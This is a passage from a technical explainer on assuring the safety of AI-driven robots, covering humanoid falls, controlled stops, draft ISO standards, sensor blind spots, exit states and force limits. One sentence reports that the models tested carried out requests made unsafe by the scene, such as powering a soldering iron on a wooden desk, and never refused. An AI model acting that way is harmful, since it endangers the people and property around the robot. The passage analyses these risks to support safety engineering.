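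If every hazardous task that gets through counts as a dangerous failure, PL b allows at most one every 100,000 hours. The gate could then miss at most one hazardous task in 2,000. Testers could support that figure by running about 6,000 hazardous tasks without a miss, which is manageable. But those tasks would have to resemble the ones people will give the robot, and nobody has a list of those.

### When does the list become open-ended?

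Existing lists of hazards overlap but differ. Chang and colleagues began with 57 candidate types from safety standards and insurance surveys and kept 17, partly because their simulator couldn't represent some of the rest, such as gas leaks and chemical burns. Chen and colleagues use seven categories, including privacy. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) has 13, including steps done in the wrong order.

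The number of categories matters less than the number of combinations within them. A phone and a bowl of water are harmless apart, but not if the robot puts the phone in the water. With 100 kinds of object, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. The state of the objects matters too. In one task from Sun and Zhang's *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), the robot has to turn on a switch, which is dangerous only because the switch powers a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk. On tasks like this, where the scene makes an ordinary request unsafe, the models they tested reached an unsafe outcome 71% to 100% of the time and never refused.

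A safety function can stay narrow as long as its limit is the same for every task. Loss of suction is dangerous whether the gripper holds a gearbox or a saucepan, so one function covers both. If the limit depends on what an object is and what lies next to it, engineers need either a rule for each combination or a model that can judge all of them. Such a model takes the same open-ended images and instructions as the policy and, like the policy, probably belongs in Class III of ISO/IEC TR 5469, the class with no known assurance methods. The safety argument therefore can't rely on the model, although it may prevent many accidents.

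Few of these hazards arise in the sorting cell. The closed bin holds only known parts, which rules out pans, medicine and knives, and grip monitoring, a tool interlock and a weight check cover most of the rest. A few functions like these would not be enough in a kitchen, where the same robot could meet thousands of combinations and only a general check on meaning could cover most of them.

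## What if the robot cannot safely stop or has to touch people?

The arm in the sorting cell can stop at any moment without falling over, and nobody has to touch it while it works. Other robots lack one or both of these advantages. A humanoid that stops to avoid hurting someone can fall on them, and a robot that helps people out of bed has to touch them.

### Why cutting power makes a humanoid fall

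A humanoid stays upright by constantly making small joint movements. A category 0 stop cuts the power, so joints without brakes fold and the robot collapses. Braked joints don't prevent a fall either, according to RPTU, a German university developing a safety system for humanoids, because they turn the robot into a standing pendulum, which falls over uncontrollably. With its joints locked, the robot stays up only while its weight is over its feet, and in mid-stride it often isn't.

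In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of the robot-safety company FORT Robotics, warns that such a fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that triggered the stop. He gives the example of a 150-pound machine, or 68 kilograms. If a robot 1.7 metres tall topples like a rigid rod, its head hits the floor at

v = √(3gL) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7 metres per second

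where L is its height. On the way down it can hit anyone within 1.7 metres of its feet. The separation formula doesn't allow for this. Keeping people clear of a fall would increase the 1.45 metres from the earlier example to 3.15, or more if the robot falls with its arms stretched out.

A humanoid therefore needs a controlled stop, during which it has to keep balancing. In the simplest model of walking, a robot moving at speed v with its centre of mass at height h can come to rest in one step if it puts its foot at a distance of

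x = v · √(h/g)

ahead of its centre of mass. At 1 metre per second, with the centre of mass 0.9 metres up, that is 30 centimetres. If there is a box or somebody's foot in that spot, the robot has to find another way to stop. Until it is stable, it needs power, working joint and tilt sensors, and software that decides where to step.

The software that keeps a robot balanced may belong to the policy that the partition left unassured. If one learned policy both moves the arms and keeps the robot balanced, the safety layer can't simply override it without making the robot fall. The designer can give the safety layer its own controller for sitting or kneeling down, or separate a small balance controller from the large policy that chooses what to do, so that only the small controller needs assurance. But the small controller can recover only from some positions, so the safety layer has to take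 over before the policy makes the robot lean too far with a heavy load. Proving that the safety layer will always take over in time is far harder than proving that a relay cuts power.

### How one humanoid maker deals with it

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company changed the safety system of its humanoid, Digit. The third generation at first had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added an external safety controller, but Digit would fall if it had trouble communicating with that controller. The company later put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which brings Digit to rest before cutting the power. The onboard controller provides safety functions at PL d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. Agility gives no rating for the balancing software that has to work during the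 stop, so the rating of the whole function is unknown.

Agility still keeps every Digit in the field behind barriers whenever its movement or a fall could endanger people. It designed Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, to work without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people nearby and can then stop or sit down. Sitting is a sensible safe state because a seated robot has less distance to fall. But if sitting down took two seconds, a person could walk 3.2 metres before the robot was stable.

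NVIDIA supplies the computer for Digit's person detection. NVIDIA and Agility plan to check the robot's safety software and AI components against standards including IEC 61508, ISO 13849 and ISO/IEC TR 5469 before an outside body certifies them. Agility is thus applying the narrow approach to a robot whose safe state is hard to assure.

Agility's customers have run Digit for more than 65,000 hours. Even if it had never failed dangerously in that time, those hours would support a claim of PL a at most. They also provide little evidence about detecting people, because earlier models worked behind barriers.

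Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that Agility is adding a handheld stop device and off-robot sensing from FORT, and that its Digit 5 robot will ship in 2027. Outside sensors can cover areas the robot can't see, but the link to them may fail, so Digit must be able to stop safely without them.

Bivans wants robots to slow down, change route or pause long before they need an emergency stop. The safety layer would continuously calculate the risk from the robot's speed, the floor's friction and the height of the centre of mass. This would probably prevent many falls, but somebody would have to assure each of those measurements, so the safety layer would no longer be very narrow. RPTU's project goes further and trains the safety system to judge hazardous situations from the robot's own viewpoint, which is a much larger learned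 function than a person detector.

### ISO 25785-1

No published ISO standard covers balancing robots in industry. In its proposal for one, ISO notes that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, that the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and that the service-robot standard, ISO 13482, doesn't cover industrial sites.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In June 2026 it was at stage 30.20, which means the committee was commenting on a draft. The draft still needs a vote across ISO and final approval. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), so publication is unlikely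 before mid-2028, and Digit 5 should reach customers before then.

The draft applies only to workplaces that restrict public access, and it excludes dangerous loads such as molten metal and acids. Part 1 covers the robot, and a separate Part 2 will cover its use in a particular application. Novanta, which takes part in the work, says the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. This approach would allow learned balance controllers, but assessors will still need a way to judge them.

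### Blind spots close to the body

A humanoid carries its sensors with it, and people right beside it are often the hardest to see. A camera 1.3 metres above the floor that looks straight ahead with a vertical field of view of 60 degrees can't see the floor within 2.25 metres. Someone crouching with their head 0.7 metres above the floor disappears from view completely at about 1 metre. A box in the robot's arms hides even more. A simple motion detector like the one in the Fraunhofer lab wouldn't solve this, because everything in the image moves when the robot walks.

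Several companies hope that radar will help. *Der tote Winkel der Humanoiden* (Stockhausen, 2026) reports on a visit to Waveye, a Stuttgart company whose imaging radar is built into a humanoid's chest. ARENA2036, a research factory in the same city, describes a trial that combines Waveye's radar sensors with a 360-degree camera. Texas Instruments, which sells radar chips, points out that dust, steam and changing light can degrade camera images, whereas radar doesn't depend on light and measures speed directly.

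A radar on the chest can't detect people behind the robot, so full coverage requires several radars. Texas Instruments advertises SIL 2 only for hardware integrity, not for detecting a person curled up by the robot's feet. According to Delta's *Argus A3 Imaging Radar*, Waveye's sensor also uses AI to tell people from robots. If the robot slows down only for people, that classifier needs the same kind of evidence as a camera-based person detector.

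### Stops in the middle of a task

Stopping can also cause harm when the robot itself is stable. If an arm has trapped somebody's hand against a table, locking the brakes keeps the hand trapped. If the arm is pouring hot oil when it stops, the oil keeps flowing.

In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) proposes that engineers define approved exit states for such cases, so that a robot ends an action properly when somebody withdraws its permission to continue. A supervisor might cancel a job, for example, even when there is no fault or hazard. Some factory equipment already has suitable exits, such as valves that move to a fixed position when they lose power. The PackML standard defines states for packaging machines, and ISA-88 defines them for batch processes. Engineers should check which actions these exits cover. The table applies exit states to a few examples.

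| Action | If the robot simply stops | Possible exit |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying a heavy part | The part hangs in the air | Lower it onto a clear surface |
| Pressing on a trapped hand | The hand stays trapped | Back away slowly |
| Pouring hot oil | The oil keeps flowing | Tilt the container upright, then stop |
| Carrying a beam with a worker | The worker is left holding the other end | Lower it at the worker's pace |
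| Helping a patient stand up | The patient is left half-standing | Lower the patient back onto the seat |

Each of these exits requires movement, so the controller that carries it out needs assurance too. The safety layer must also select the right exit. If it relies on the policy to report the current task, a wrong report can trigger the wrong movement, which makes the policy safety-critical again. For some tasks, the safety layer can instead use a simple measurement, such as the weight in the gripper.

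Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing exits by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing what the robot does with the approved plan. This is slow when the dangerous phase is short. If the exit fails during 0.2 seconds of a 20-second task, a random test hits that phase 1% of the time, and testers need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of finding it. They can do this for the sorting cell's 36 placements. But a robot that accepts open instructions may be given tasks that nobody foresaw, and exits for those tasks can't be approved in advance.

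### When the task requires contact

In care work, object handovers and shared lifting, the person has to be within the robot's reach and often touches it. Separation monitoring would stop the robot before the task could begin, so the builder has to switch the monitoring off or set its distance to zero during that task. Even a perfect person detector is then no use as a stop signal, because the person is supposed to be there.

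In Tech Briefs, Agility's Melonee Wise distinguishes collaborative safety, which lets a person and a robot touch the same piece at the same time, from cooperative safety, which lets them work near each other. She said there were "zero" cooperatively safe humanoids. Agility aims to make Digit 5 cooperatively safe, with people at a safe distance, so even this robot isn't meant for shared lifting.

The main alternative to keeping a distance is power and force limiting, which allows contact but keeps it too weak to injure. Many small industrial arms already work this way. ISO/TS 15066 gives force and pressure limits for 12 regions of the body, with separate limits for quasi-static contact, where the robot clamps a body part against something, and transient contact, where the body part can recoil. The quasi-static force limit is 140 newtons for the hand or chest and 65 for the face. The transient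 limit is twice as high, except on the head, where the specification allows no increase.

The builder can convert a force limit into a speed limit with

v = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

Here F is the permitted force, k the stiffness of the body part, m_H its effective mass and m_R that of the robot. For a blow to the chest, F is 280 newtons, k is 25,000 newtons per metre and m_H is 40 kilograms. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms may move at up to 0.63 metres per second. If the whole 68-kilogram humanoid counts as one moving mass, it may walk at up to only 0.35 metres per second, less than a quarter of normal walking speed. This limit applies only while the robot stays upright, because limiting the force of its motors doesn't limit the force of a fall.

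Power and force limiting needs no learned component, because a safety controller can enforce limits on force and speed without recognising anybody. The builder still has to measure real collisions, as Bricher and Müller did for their screwdriving arm.

The force and pressure limits don't protect people from sharp tools, heat or chemicals. For the hand, the permitted pressure is roughly 190 to 300 newtons per square centimetre, depending on the spot. A screwdriver tip with an area of 2 square millimetres reaches the upper figure at 6 newtons, about the weight of a 600-gram object, and a blade can cut skin with less force. Builders therefore have to cover or exclude sharp tools.

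The pressure limits come from a study of when 100 healthy adults began to feel pain. A frail patient may have thinner skin and weaker bones, may not feel pain normally, and may be unable to pull away. Pressure within those limits that is only uncomfortable for a factory worker could injure such a patient.

Care also requires forces much larger than the limits for accidental contact. Holding up a 70-kilogram person takes almost 700 newtons. A 140-newton cap would prevent the lift, or drop the patient if it took effect halfway. The robot has to push hard enough in the right place and gently everywhere else, which requires knowing where the patient's ribs, arms and bandages are. Assuring a system that judges where and how hard to push is much more work than assuring one that detects whether somebody is in a zone.

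### Homes

An ODD written for trained adults in a factory doesn't describe a home. Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit lists children, pets, clutter, changing light, half-hidden objects and people who move unpredictably among the difficulties (cited in Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*). The standard approach speeds don't apply to young children, and people at home often lie on sofas and floors, a pose that detectors may miss.

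Separation monitoring would often be impractical in a home, even with perfect detection. At the slow speed that needs only 0.80 metres of separation, a robot half a metre wide still can't pass anybody in a 1.2-metre hallway. It would spend much of the day stopped, and the family would have good reason to turn the monitoring off. A manual reset is no better, since the person pressing the button might be a toddler or have dementia.

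The standards for this setting are also unfinished. A Slovenian catalogue still lists the revision of ISO 13482 as unpublished. In a working draft on requirements common to industrial and service robots, ISO says that people of "any age or ability" may use service robots, which fairly describes a household but is a very demanding ODD. *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a set of slides by Prather from the standards body ASTM, lists dynamic stability and untrained users among the risks that existing standards overlook. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards.

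Agility Robotics wants to start in industry and later move into homes. It told the US Senate's commerce committee that the robotics industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data". Starting in factories is sensible, and experience with falls and hardware faults there should carry over to homes. Evidence about detecting people will carry over much less, because a million encounters with adult workers reveal little about whether a robot can detect a two-year-old under a blanket.

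Cass argues that makers should earn trust by showing that their robots learn from every unexpected situation and failure, as self-driving car companies do. He thinks humanoids are about a decade behind cars in this respect. His company has an interest in selling data services, but his argument is good. However, testers have to start again each time a detector is retrained.

### Which robots the partition suits today

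| Robot | Is it safe to stop? | Can people stay at a distance? | Does the partition suit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm sorting known parts | Yes, if the gripper holds | Yes | Yes |
| Wheeled factory robot that stays upright without power | Usually | Yes, with sensors all around | Yes |
| Light fixed arm handing over blunt parts | Yes, if a trapped person can get free | No | Yes, with force limits in place of a detector |
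| Humanoid behind a fence | Not without balancing | Yes | Yes, because the fence protects people |
| Humanoid among trained workers | Not without balancing | Mostly | Not yet |
| Robot that lifts patients | No | No | No |
| Household humanoid | Not without balancing | Seldom | No |

A "yes" means that, with the partition, the safety argument about collisions doesn't have to rely on the policy, but the builder still has to assure the safety layer. Humanoids among trained workers still lack an assured way to get down safely from any position the policy can put them in. If a manufacturer could demonstrate one, the remaining work on detecting people would be much the same as for the sorting cell, but with more blind spots.
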